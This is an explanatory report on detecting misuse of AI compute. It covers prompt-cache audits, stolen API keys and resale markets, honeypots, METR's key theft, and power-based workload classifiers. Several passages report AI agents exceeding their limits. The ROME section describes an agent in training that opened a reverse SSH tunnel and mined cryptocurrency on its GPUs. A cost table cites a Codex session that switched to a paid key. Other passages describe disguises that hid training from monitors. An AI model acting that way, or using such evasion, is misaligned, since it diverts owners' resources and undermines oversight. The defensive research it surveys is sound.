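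A faster response to a repeated text shows that a service caches text, which is harmless if only the customer who sent the text benefits. To test for sharing between customers, an auditor needs accounts in two different organisations. The auditor sends a random text that nobody else would use from one account, then sends the same text from the other and times the response. The auditor repeats this with new texts and compares the times with those for random texts that neither account has sent.

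Chenchen Gu and others at Stanford turned this into a formal test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They compared the two sets of response times with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the difference between two distributions and which *FineServe* used for drift. Song and colleagues report that the audit found caching at eight of 17 providers. At seven, including OpenAI, the Stanford group found that customers in different organisations shared a cache.

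An auditor using the test can choose the probability of wrongly accusing a provider. Suppose the auditor collects 250 response times of each kind and accepts a one-in-100-million chance of a false accusation. The test then detects caching only if the two distributions differ by at least about 0.28 at some point. If half of the requests for previously sent text hit the cache and are faster than almost any uncached request, the difference is about 0.5, which the test detects easily. If only one in ten hits the cache, the difference is about 0.1, which is too small for the test to detect.

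A provider that passes the test may therefore still share its cache. It may have handled the two accounts' requests on different machines, or discarded the cached text too soon for the test to detect it. Song and colleagues found that by late December 2024 the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable, even though the cache was working according to the service's own records. Audits also go out of date. Chu and colleagues already list OpenAI and DeepSeek among the providers that keep users' caches separate, so a customer with sensitive text would need to repeat the test periodically, and with each model it uses.

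## Detecting stolen accounts and diverted compute

LLMjacking is the use of stolen access to language models. Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. The provider treats the thief's calls as ordinary use and bills the customer for them. Because the models keep working normally, the customer has to notice that someone else is using the account.

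### How thieves get access and resell it

Much of the recent evidence comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which the company's threat intelligence group and Mandiant published on November 2. Thieves look for model servers that anyone on the internet can reach, or for working API keys, which developers sometimes leave in public code. More often, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), they start with a stolen cloud credential, such as the key a program uses to log in to a company's account. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes malware that searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain paid API keys in plain text.

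People who break into accounts often leave it to others to sell the access. Some services, which Google's researchers call "LLM Mixers", pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97% on underground markets. Because AI companies look for such abuse, some sellers promise free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the first account.

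A reseller has less reason than other thieves to keep the bill small, because its customers have paid for unlimited use and the key could stop working at any moment.

### What a theft costs

Mandiant responded to several of these thefts in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access. In one case, someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is an average of at least 17 calls a second at about $2 each, and covering the charges would take a month's fees from more than 16,000 subscribers.

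These victims lost enough to call in Mandiant, so the figures reflect severe thefts rather than typical ones. High daily costs aren't new. In 2024, MSSP Alert reported an estimate of up to $100,000 a day and a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. The trade seems to have grown more than the daily costs have. Infor.pl quotes Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group as saying that his team saw only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a real ecosystem.

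Small companies can lose a lot too. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* recounts a developer's Reddit post about a team of three in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month on AI services. In February, someone used the team's key to run up $82,000 in two days. The article calls this a 455-fold increase, but that figure compares two days with a month. Spending per hour rose almost 7,000-fold.

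The table shows how much each theft would have cost if the owner had stopped it after a given delay, assuming the thief spent at a steady rate.

| Theft | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers in Mexico | $140 | $1,700 | $41,000 |
| A theft costing $100,000 a day | $350 | $4,200 | $100,000 |
| The Jet Night supplier | $10,400 | $125,000 | Nearly $1 million, since it ended within eight hours |

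An alarm on daily billing data would have helped in Mexico but not against the Jet Night supplier. Even at the supplier's rate, the bill would have taken about 48 minutes to reach $100,000. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, which is eight times as fast.

### What changes when someone else uses an account

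High usage is the most obvious sign of a stolen key, but it isn't always the first. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A rule that flags the first use of a key from an unfamiliar network could catch these tests. If a company's web server has called a model from the same two addresses for a year, one tiny request from a third address is more suspicious than a doubling of traffic. The rule would also flag legitimate new servers and developers working from home, so someone needs to keep the list of known addresses up to date.

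Some thefts also stay small for long periods. Sysdig monitored attackers' calls to Amazon's Bedrock model service for several months in 2024 and counted hundreds a day for most of that time, with two large spikes in July. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports more than 85,000 calls in total. A busy company could easily overlook a few hundred extra calls a day.

The **hours of use** may reveal a smaller theft. Suppose an office assistant does 5% of its work between midnight and six in the morning. A thief who resells access to customers around the world adds 20% to the total, spread evenly over the day. Daily use rises by 20%, but night-time use doubles. A baseline for each hour of the week would detect this theft much sooner than one for the daily total. No published test measures how well this works on stolen keys.

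The region a request appears to come from can be misleading. A mixer may forward all its customers' requests through one server, so the victim would see a single new address instead of traffic from many countries. In one case, an attacker registered a domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale service. An operator who checked only the names in the log could have mistaken that traffic for the company's own.

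**Model choice** can also change when an account is stolen. TechRadar quotes Google's account of an attacker who signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and selected premium models. A company that has only used a cheap model to sort customer emails should notice its first call to an expensive one.

The same attacker checked the provider's billing pages to see how much the theft was costing, and kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. A baseline for each account doesn't catch this, because a new account has no history. If 500 accounts make 1,000 calls each, they make half a million calls in total, though no single account is especially busy. The operator has to add up use across the whole project and track how often new accounts appear.

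**Newly enabled services** may be the best signal. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the thieves turned them on. Such a victim may not monitor AI use, but any use at all would be abnormal. Mandiant advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. Companies make these changes far less often than they call a model, so a person could check every one.

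In a Mandiant case that ITmedia describes, an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder enabled an AI service, started large machines, installed their own AI software and changed the firewall so that outsiders could use it. They also created an account with editing rights, then requested a larger GPU allowance and ran several 48-processor machines at the victim's expense. An alarm on the request for more GPUs would have gone off before much of the spending. An alarm on GPU use might have gone off too late, or never, if nobody had expected the company to have those GPUs.

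### What providers record and look for

Cloud logs divide activity into management events and data events. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* explains that providers usually record management events by default, while customers have to turn on logging for data events. The guide recommends checking both kinds for each service to see which would reveal abuse. Customers can also log prompts to see what a thief is doing with the model, but this stores legitimate users' private text too.

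The Google Cloud detector and the AWS guidance described earlier are designed to catch unusual sessions of a customer's own agents. A thief who uses a stolen key from another computer may never create a session in the monitored agent, so the customer also needs alarms on the account's total use, keys and settings.

A provider can compare activity across customers, which a single customer can't do. If a mixer uses keys from 30 companies through the same server, each company sees one unfamiliar address, while the provider can see 30 unrelated customers calling from it. A legitimate gateway serving several customers would produce the same pattern, so the provider would still have to find out who runs the server.

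Gateways that a company runs itself need a separate check, because they often store keys for several providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that AI agents that attacked Amazon's decoy servers in October and November 2026 prioritized gateways for this reason. In one of Mandiant's cases, an intruder used a flaw in the gateway software LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. An intruder with administrator access might be able to alter the gateway's logs, so the company should regularly compare the gateway's totals with the provider's bill.

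### Decoys and Symantec's honeypot

Thieves have to find an exposed server before they can use it. Researchers at the security company GreyNoise and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, noticed callers asking models how many states there are in the United States. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports 27,000 such requests. The answer confirms that a model is running and can help to identify which one. Each request costs almost nothing, so a spending monitor would miss it.

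A *honeypot* is a decoy that imitates an exposed server. It has no legitimate users, so it detects these callers easily and mostly avoids the problem of finding rare attacks among a million harmless sessions. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 attack sessions on their honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026.

The security company Symantec published a similar study on October 21, 2026. Its honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that most of the requests were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files.

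One caller sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent. The instructions defined about 74 tools and authorised the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. A day later, the model received a request from another address to decode a string, which was a script for installing a miner.

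Infosecurity Magazine reports that the stolen model was meant to do the planning, while the tool's own software attacked other victims. The model's owner might therefore see only long inputs and a growing number of calls, with no attack traffic. The tool definitions would be a useful clue, because the server's usual callers might define no tools. If each definition took 150 tokens, together they would add about 11,000 tokens to every call.

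The honeypot didn't run the attacker's tools, so the study shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how often it succeeded. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec didn't say how many attackers or compromised victims there were. The article also claims that the criminals stole sensitive data, but the honeypot can't establish that.

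A company can apply the same idea to its own credentials by leaving a decoy key in a private code repository. No program uses the key, so any attempt to use it probably means someone has been searching the repository. The decoy won't reveal the theft of a real key from somewhere else.

### Three weeks at METR

An organisation that uses AI heavily can overlook even a very large theft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, lost control of a key in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, with an internet-accessible dashboard that required a login. The researcher had used AI to write the dashboard, and a fault in the code silently turned off the login check, so anyone could use the dashboard for several days (METR, 2026).

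METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and added a credential that let them return to the server. Over three weeks they used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits, or roughly $29,000 a day. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that amount in cash.

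METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, and staff were used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them unrelated to high usage. Its internal dashboard did not show every user the data on rate-limited requests. And METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so no budget could run out, and that kind of key didn't allow a spending limit.

The first reason illustrates Axelsson's warning about false alarms. The thief's heavy use may well have caused real rate-limit errors, but staff had learned not to take such errors seriously after seeing many spurious ones. As part of its response, METR removed "noise" alerts and added new ones for spending and unusual key use.

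METR recognised the theft when it realised that the increase in usage did not belong to an evaluation. An organisation could make that comparison automatically. If the provider metered $M$ tokens on a given day, and the organisation's own job $j$ recorded $R_j$ tokens, the unexplained use is

$$U = M-\sum_j R_j .$$

Suppose an organisation uses an average of 2 billion tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 800 million, and a thief adds 1 billion. The total is 1.25 standard deviations above its mean, so a three-sigma alarm would not go off. Suppose also that the organisation's own records normally do not account for 40 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 20 million. The theft raises this unexplained use to 1.04 billion, which is 50 standard deviations above normal.

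This comparison works only if nearly every legitimate job keeps a record. A researcher's agents on a personal server might not keep one, and their use would then look like theft. At METR, that false alarm would still have been useful, because it would have led someone to the server before the attacker found it. The comparison fails if the thief works through the organisation's own agents or gateway, because the organisation's records would then include the stolen tokens.

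### How a firewall exposed ROME

The best-known case of diverted compute involves an AI agent in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes ROME, a model built for long computing tasks. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. ROME ran commands in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

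Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, either a misconfigured limit on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and its records of the agent's actions. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the logs showed the model starting the calls that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent opened a *reverse SSH tunnel*, a connection from inside the network that lets someone outside send commands back in. The paper also reports that the agent used GPUs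 assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts didn't ask for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks didn't require them.

The paper stresses that the first signal came from network security data, not training curves. Training curves show averages such as the reward per attempt, which don't depend on where a server sends its traffic. If ten attempts in a thousand opened a connection to a mining service but still completed their tasks, the average reward would stay the same.

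GPU use might not have revealed the mining either. The paper explains that most attempts finish quickly while a few run much longer, which leaves many GPUs underused as they wait. A miner could use that spare capacity without slowing training much. (Recognising mining from a chip's power use or hardware counters requires other measurements.)

Matching timestamps are weaker evidence when agents run code more often. If agents on a server run code 10% of the time, the chance that five unrelated alerts would all fall within those periods is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. But the team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If some agent is running code at almost every moment, almost every alert will coincide with an agent's action by chance. The logged commands are therefore much stronger evidence than the timing, but the paper's account of the incident doesn't quote them.

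It also doesn't give dates, the number of alerts or affected episodes, or the amount of computing time or money lost. It doesn't identify the mining software, the currency or the account that would have received the proceeds. It doesn't explain how the traffic got out, although the team's software is supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access.

These gaps leave open a less surprising explanation for the mining, that ROME installed a package containing a hidden miner. Its training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and installing such a package would also involve a tool call that led to mining traffic. The paper says the agent "proactively" started the relevant calls, which suggests otherwise, but without the commands, outsiders can't tell whether ROME wrote a mining command or ran someone else's program. The reverse tunnel is harder to explain as an accident,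 though a malicious package could open one too. The commands, the sandbox's process records and the identity of the receiving account's owner would show where the miner came from, though they might not reveal a motive.

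## Telling workloads apart by power use and hardware counters

A firewall exposed ROME's mining, but a firewall could miss a miner that sends little traffic. The chip's activity is another source of evidence. Training a model, answering requests and mining cryptocurrency can all keep a GPU busy, but each uses the GPU's circuits, memory and connections differently. A classifier can learn these differences from power readings or from *hardware performance counters*, which are processor registers that count low-level events such as cache misses.

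### How training, inference and mining differ

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

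Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) write in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update makes training especially easy to recognise. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, leaving the arithmetic units partly idle and briefly lowering power use at each update.

A mining program repeats one calculation with different inputs until a result meets a target. It has no phases comparable to those of training, and each chip can search on its own.

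| Workload | Power rhythm | Memory traffic | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Repeated steps, with a dip at each update | Heavy during updates | Regular exchanges of weights and corrections when several chips share a job |
| Inference | Rises and falls with requests | Heavy during decode | Exchanges of intermediate results if the model is split across chips |
| Mining | Usually steady | Depends on the currency | Very little |

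None of these signs is conclusive alone. Some cryptocurrencies use calculations designed to require a lot of memory traffic, and a busy inference server can draw steady power for hours.

### From readings to a classification

A classifier usually works on a *window*, a short stretch of readings such as 30 seconds. The software reduces each window to a few summary numbers, called features, such as average power and how much it varies. To find a rhythm, it can compare the readings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with the same readings shifted by $k$ steps:

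$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}.$$

If power dips every six seconds and the software takes one reading a second, $r_k$ peaks at $k=6$. Readings one second apart can't resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, so they can't show the shape of an optimizer update that lasts a fraction of a second.

Features can also describe how measurements move together. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) took 540 readings from each of seven GPU sensors over about a minute. They reduced these to 28 numbers, one for how much each sensor varied and one for how each pair of sensors varied together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the workload from these numbers. The forest mostly did better than the neural networks they tried.

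### How accurate the classifiers are

Tang and colleagues used computing cluster logs from *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021). The table compares their results with those of two studies from 2026.

| Study | Readings | Data | Classes | Accuracy | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Seven GPU sensors, about nine times a second | 3,430 training jobs | 26 kinds of neural network | 93.0% | Other GPU recordings, possibly from the same jobs |
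| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not | 98.2% | Other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current from an external probe, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one GPU | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% | Language models absent from the training data |

The 93% figure is for windows from the middle of a job. The same method reached only 82% on the first minute, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network. An operator who wants to identify a job should therefore wait until it is properly under way.

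The test may also have been too easy. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings because many jobs used several GPUs. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, but don't say whether they kept recordings from one job together. If they split the recordings at random, a test recording from a job with five GPUs had a 99.8% chance of having a near-copy from the same job in the training data. The dataset also contains only AI training, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could recognise inference or mining.

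Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from a run together in either the training set or the test set. In a harder test, they removed every run of one undisguised workload from the training data and tested the classifier on that workload. Average accuracy was still 97.6%. The classifier also worked on GPU models absent from its training data, provided that data covered a variety of others. When they trained it on data from a single consumer GPU, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

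The classifier detected 98.9% of training runs and had a false positive rate of 3.06%. Training made up 62% of the runs in the dataset. If training made up only 1% of the runs on a cluster, the same error rates would mean that about 25% of the runs flagged as training were actually training.

Cryptocurrency mining has received less attention in this work. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs, but their classifier only separates GPUs that are training a model from those that are not. It would correctly label both a miner and a legitimate video-processing job "not training". A company worried about stolen computing time needs a classifier with a separate class for mining. In earlier work described by Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues used performance counters to look for hidden miners. They expected that a miner could disguise itself by limiting its activity, but would earn less.

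### When the operator hides the work

Much of the recent research concerns a hypothetical international agreement that limits AI training. An inspector would have to check whether a data centre that reports only inference is secretly training a model, and the operator could disguise the training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. When they left one family out of the training data, the classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on that family, or 95.2% excluding attacks designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. In one such attack, the operator placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so training took up less than half of each window and the classifier labelled both windows by the other work in them. Overlapping windows would make this attack harder.

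The most successful disguise was diluted LoRA, which runs many batches of inference between training updates. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its updates are short. The classifier caught only 43% of diluted LoRA training when it had not seen the method before.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a similar disguise with a current probe clamped around the GPU's power cables. Their classifier, trained on other disguises, detected 48–88% of diluted LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip of an optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. This suggests that one reading a second misses useful evidence, though the two studies used different workloads and hardware. The disguises in the probe study also reduced training speed by 28–69%, so at the upper end a hidden training run would take more than three times as long.

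A probe's readings are also hard for the operator to fake. The GPU's built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, and that software could replay an old recording of inference. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

### Checking declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has the inspector record only the work that the operator has declared, then look for anything that differs from it. The inspector therefore doesn't need to predict every way an operator might disguise other work. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on recordings of idle time, prefill and decode. The monitor examined five-second windows, one starting each second, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual.

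Over a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 GPUs produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. The test used one GPU and one small model, and all the episodes were disguised the same way, by alternating between training and inference. A conventional classifier that had not learned this disguise also caught all 188.

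The recordings of declared work are the method's weak point. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of declared work, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to these recordings reduced detection to zero for a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would conclude that it worked. An inspector could guard against this by watching the operator closely while making the recordings and by also testing the monitor with disguised training.

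Recognising the kind of work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

$$P(t)=r(t)F(t)+P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each one takes and $P_0$ is the power used for everything else. The operator can change $r$ by using a different number format or voltage. If $r$ halves, the same power can support twice as many operations. Total power on its own therefore limits hidden computation only weakly.

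This also weakens the argument that training must use three times as much energy as inference. The ratio holds when each operation takes the same energy, but a dishonest operator can run declared work inefficiently and hidden work efficiently. The timing of each step may be harder to disguise than total energy use.

### The record on malware

Researchers have tried for longer to recognise malicious software on ordinary processors, and their results give reason for caution about high accuracy figures. Demme, Maycock and colleagues published an influential early study in 2013, *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*. Malware authors often rewrite a program's code to evade antivirus software, but the new version must still do the same job. A program that secretly records a phone's location, for example, must obtain the location, store it and send it out. Demme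 and colleagues reasoned that these activities would leave similar patterns in the counters even after the code changed.

In one study, researchers collected hardware counter readings from 503 malicious and 210 other programs on Android phone processors and Intel computers. For some mobile malware, they detected new variants with nearly 90% accuracy and a 3% false positive rate. This supports using counters to find variants of known malware, but it is weaker evidence that counters can find new kinds.

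Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) challenged this line of research in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*. They found that several earlier studies had split their data by recording instead of by program, so recordings of the same program appeared in both the training and the test data. A classifier could therefore score well on the test by recognizing individual programs from its training data. A defender who already has the exact program can detect it more simply and reliably by comparing hashes.

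Zhou and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs. They repeated tenfold cross-validation 1,000 times, with no program in both the training and test data. The best method, a random forest, had an average F1 score of 81%. A detector that flagged every program in this evenly divided set would score 67%. More than 20% of the random forest's alarms were false, even though half the programs were malicious. Zhou and colleagues calculate that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a standard installation of Windows 7.

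They also added ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, to the text editor Notepad++. None of their classifiers detected the combination, even after training on each program separately. One reason is that harmless and malicious encryption can produce the same counter readings. Ransomware is malicious because the attacker holds the key, and the counters don't record who holds it.

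Das and colleagues showed in 2019 that measurement errors undermine many studies of this kind. A processor core switches rapidly between programs. If the monitoring software doesn't save and restore the counts at each switch, it can attribute one program's events to another. Interruptions by the operating system can also add events that the program didn't cause. A classifier trained on such data may learn how busy the computer was instead of what the program did.

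In *A Cautionary Tale*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote that many researchers had since avoided the flaws they described. Readers still need to check each study. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026) used 3,700 samples each of malicious and harmless activity in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, a 2024 conference paper they later posted online. They trained on 70% of the samples and tested on 30%, but when describing the split, they don't say whether they kept all samples from each program in the same set. One neural network reached 82% accuracy with 16 counters and 77% with two, and both figures could be too high if samples from the same program appeared in both sets.

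### Cache attacks and altered images

Counters may be more useful when an attack depends on unusual hardware activity. In one kind of cache attack, the attacker fills part of a processor's cache with their own data, waits for another program to run and measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, which can reveal a secret key. Repeatedly filling and checking the cache tends to cause many cache misses, which the processor counts.

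Foreman (2018) reviews defences of this kind in *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*. *Attack detection based on machine learning algorithms* (2022) uses counters to detect Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that make a processor handle secret data in ways that leave traces in its cache. These attacks can cause many cache misses, but so can a large database search. A detector therefore has to look for the attacker's repeated pattern of filling and checking the cache, and its designers have to test it on harmless programs that use a lot of memory.

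In a cloud, the attacker and victim may run in separate virtual machines on one processor. The provider can compare cache activity across them, but each customer can see at most part of it. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the counter readings taken inside a virtual machine matched those from the same program running directly on the hardware, and most correlated poorly. A provider would therefore need to build its baseline in the environment it monitors.

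Researchers have also used hardware measurements to look for *adversarial inputs*, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An altered photograph of a dog may still look like a dog to a person, but the network labels it a cat. Because the network processes this image differently from a normal cat photograph, the network's memory use or power draw may differ too. A defender can record normal measurements for each label and flag an image whose measurements don't fit its label.

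*How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (2018) describes collecting such measurements on an ordinary processor without seeing the image. AdvHunter, a method from 2024, uses counters to detect altered images, and *AdvScan* (2026) uses power. Both approaches would be harder to use on a server that processes many images together, because the measurements would describe the whole batch, and one altered image among 64 would contribute only a small part of the signal.

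### What carries over to AI chips

A cluster that only serves a few models is in some ways easier to monitor than a personal computer. It runs a short list of programs, so an operator can record each one and build a baseline like Kimpson's. A research cluster is harder to monitor because its users keep writing new programs. Researchers also have fewer standard programs for testing detectors on AI chips than on personal computers, for which there are large collections of harmless and malicious software. They can still apply the main lesson of the malware studies by testing the classifier on whole programs, models and machines it has never seen.

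A power trace can't isolate one customer's request, because it shows the combined power use of every request in the batch. But it can reveal a separate training job on the same chip, because that job changes how the chip's total power use rises and falls.

Access to counters is also more restricted. The basic GPU readings that Rahman and Tajdari used place no noticeable burden on the chip, but detailed counters can require profiling software. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system whose profiling added 1,200–5,300% to running time. At the lower figure, a one-hour job would take 13 hours. That may be acceptable for examining one suspicious program, but not for monitoring a whole cluster.

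Someone who can't trust any of the chip's readings may still be able to test whether it is busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes four kinds of test, including large matrix calculations and checks on what the GPU holds in memory. The tests may take longer if another job is using the chip, so a slow result can show that the chip is in use, but it doesn't identify the other job.

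### Faulty machines that look suspicious

Hardware faults are a major source of false alarms in large training clusters. The machines in a training job often have to finish each step together, so one slow machine makes all the others wait. If a hidden miner makes one GPU's steps take 10% longer, the whole job could slow down by a similar amount, and the other machines could draw less power while they wait. An overheating chip or a damaged network cable can have the same effect.

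*Minder* (2024) reports that a training job can encounter two such faults a day on average. It describes a system that had monitored training jobs on up to thousands of machines for more than a year. The system looks for distinctive patterns in a faulty machine's measurements, which can appear some time before the whole job stops. It reacts within 3.6 seconds on average, with a precision of 0.904 and an F1 score of 0.893, which together imply that it catches about 88% of faults.

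Minder's precision applies to faults, not attacks. If a job had two faults a day and one hidden miner a year, and the system detected both equally well, about one alarm in 731 would be caused by a miner. Staff would have good reason to treat any given alarm as a hardware problem and might restart the machine, which could stop the miner and erase the evidence.

To help separate the two, staff can remove the suspicious machine from the job without restarting it and check its power use while it should be idle. Continued GPU activity suggests that another program is running, and the host's process list may identify it. If the machine draws little power when idle but runs a standard test program slowly, a fault is more likely. A miner that stops when it detects a test could still pass, so staff should also compare the machine's earlier power readings with those of other machines doing the same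 work.

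## What resource data can and cannot show about intent

Staff can often tell a hidden miner from a hardware fault with an extra measurement. Sometimes no extra measurement helps, because two causes produce the same resource use in every situation. This is often true of intent, since people and agents can do the same work for different reasons.

### When two causes produce the same data

Suppose $x$ stands for everything an operator has measured, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two possible causes. Bayes' theorem gives their relative odds:

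$$\frac{P(C_1\mid x)}{P(C_2\mid x)}=\frac{P(C_1)}{P(C_2)}\times\frac{P(x\mid C_1)}{P(x\mid C_2)}.$$

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the measurements under one cause divided by their probability under the other. If both causes produce the same distribution of measurements, the ratio is always 1 and the measurements do not change the odds. Statisticians say that such data cannot *identify* the cause.

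Collecting more of the same data doesn't help when both causes produce the same distribution of readings. Let $D$ be the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one reading when $C_1$ is the true cause. After $n$ independent readings, the total averages $nD$. If the distributions differ slightly, so that $D=0.01$, a thousand readings typically shift the odds by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. If they are identical, $D=0$ and the total is still zero after a billion readings. A more sophisticated detector doesn't help either, because any score it computes from $x$ also has the same distribution under both causes.

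A different kind of measurement may distinguish two causes that look identical in one record. For example, two programs with identical power use may connect to different network addresses. An operator who can't tell two causes apart therefore needs to check another record, because more data from the same one wouldn't help.

### One surge, four causes

Suppose a company's spending on models jumps from $500 to $40,000 a day. A faulty agent may be stuck, an outsider may have stolen a key, an employee may have started a large project, or an agent may be acting beyond its instructions. The table gives a real case of each.

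| Cause | Case | Spending | What identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The accounting agent that kept retrying a correction | About $50,000 in under an hour | A corrupted record and a tool that failed on it |
| Outside attacker | The key stolen from METR | About $29,000 a day for three weeks | Use that matched none of METR's evaluations |
| Legitimate use | Peter Steinberger's coding agents | About $43,500 a day for 30 days | Steinberger's own account of the work |
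| Agent beyond its instructions | The Codex session that switched to a paid key | About $453 in a day | Scripts in the session's transcript |

Steinberger created the open-source assistant OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, he ran about 100 Codex agents at once on that project. In 30 days they made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. The bill was $1,305,088.81, which OpenAI covered. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes.

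This legitimate project cost about one and a half times as much per day as the theft at METR. It averaged about three requests a second, close to the accounting agent's four. Steinberger had chosen a faster, more expensive mode, and without it the bill would have been about $300,000, or $10,000 a day. The same work could therefore cost more or less per day than the theft, depending on one setting.

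Long duration is no better as a sign of trouble. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes giving Codex an empty code repository and asking it to build a design tool. Codex ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. A nine-hour limit, matching the length of Doom666's compaction loop, would have stopped this run little more than a third of the way through. The developer could tell the run was making progress because Codex tested its work after each milestone and repaired what failed. The post showcases OpenAI's own product, so it is better evidence of how long a legitimate run can last than of how good the code was.

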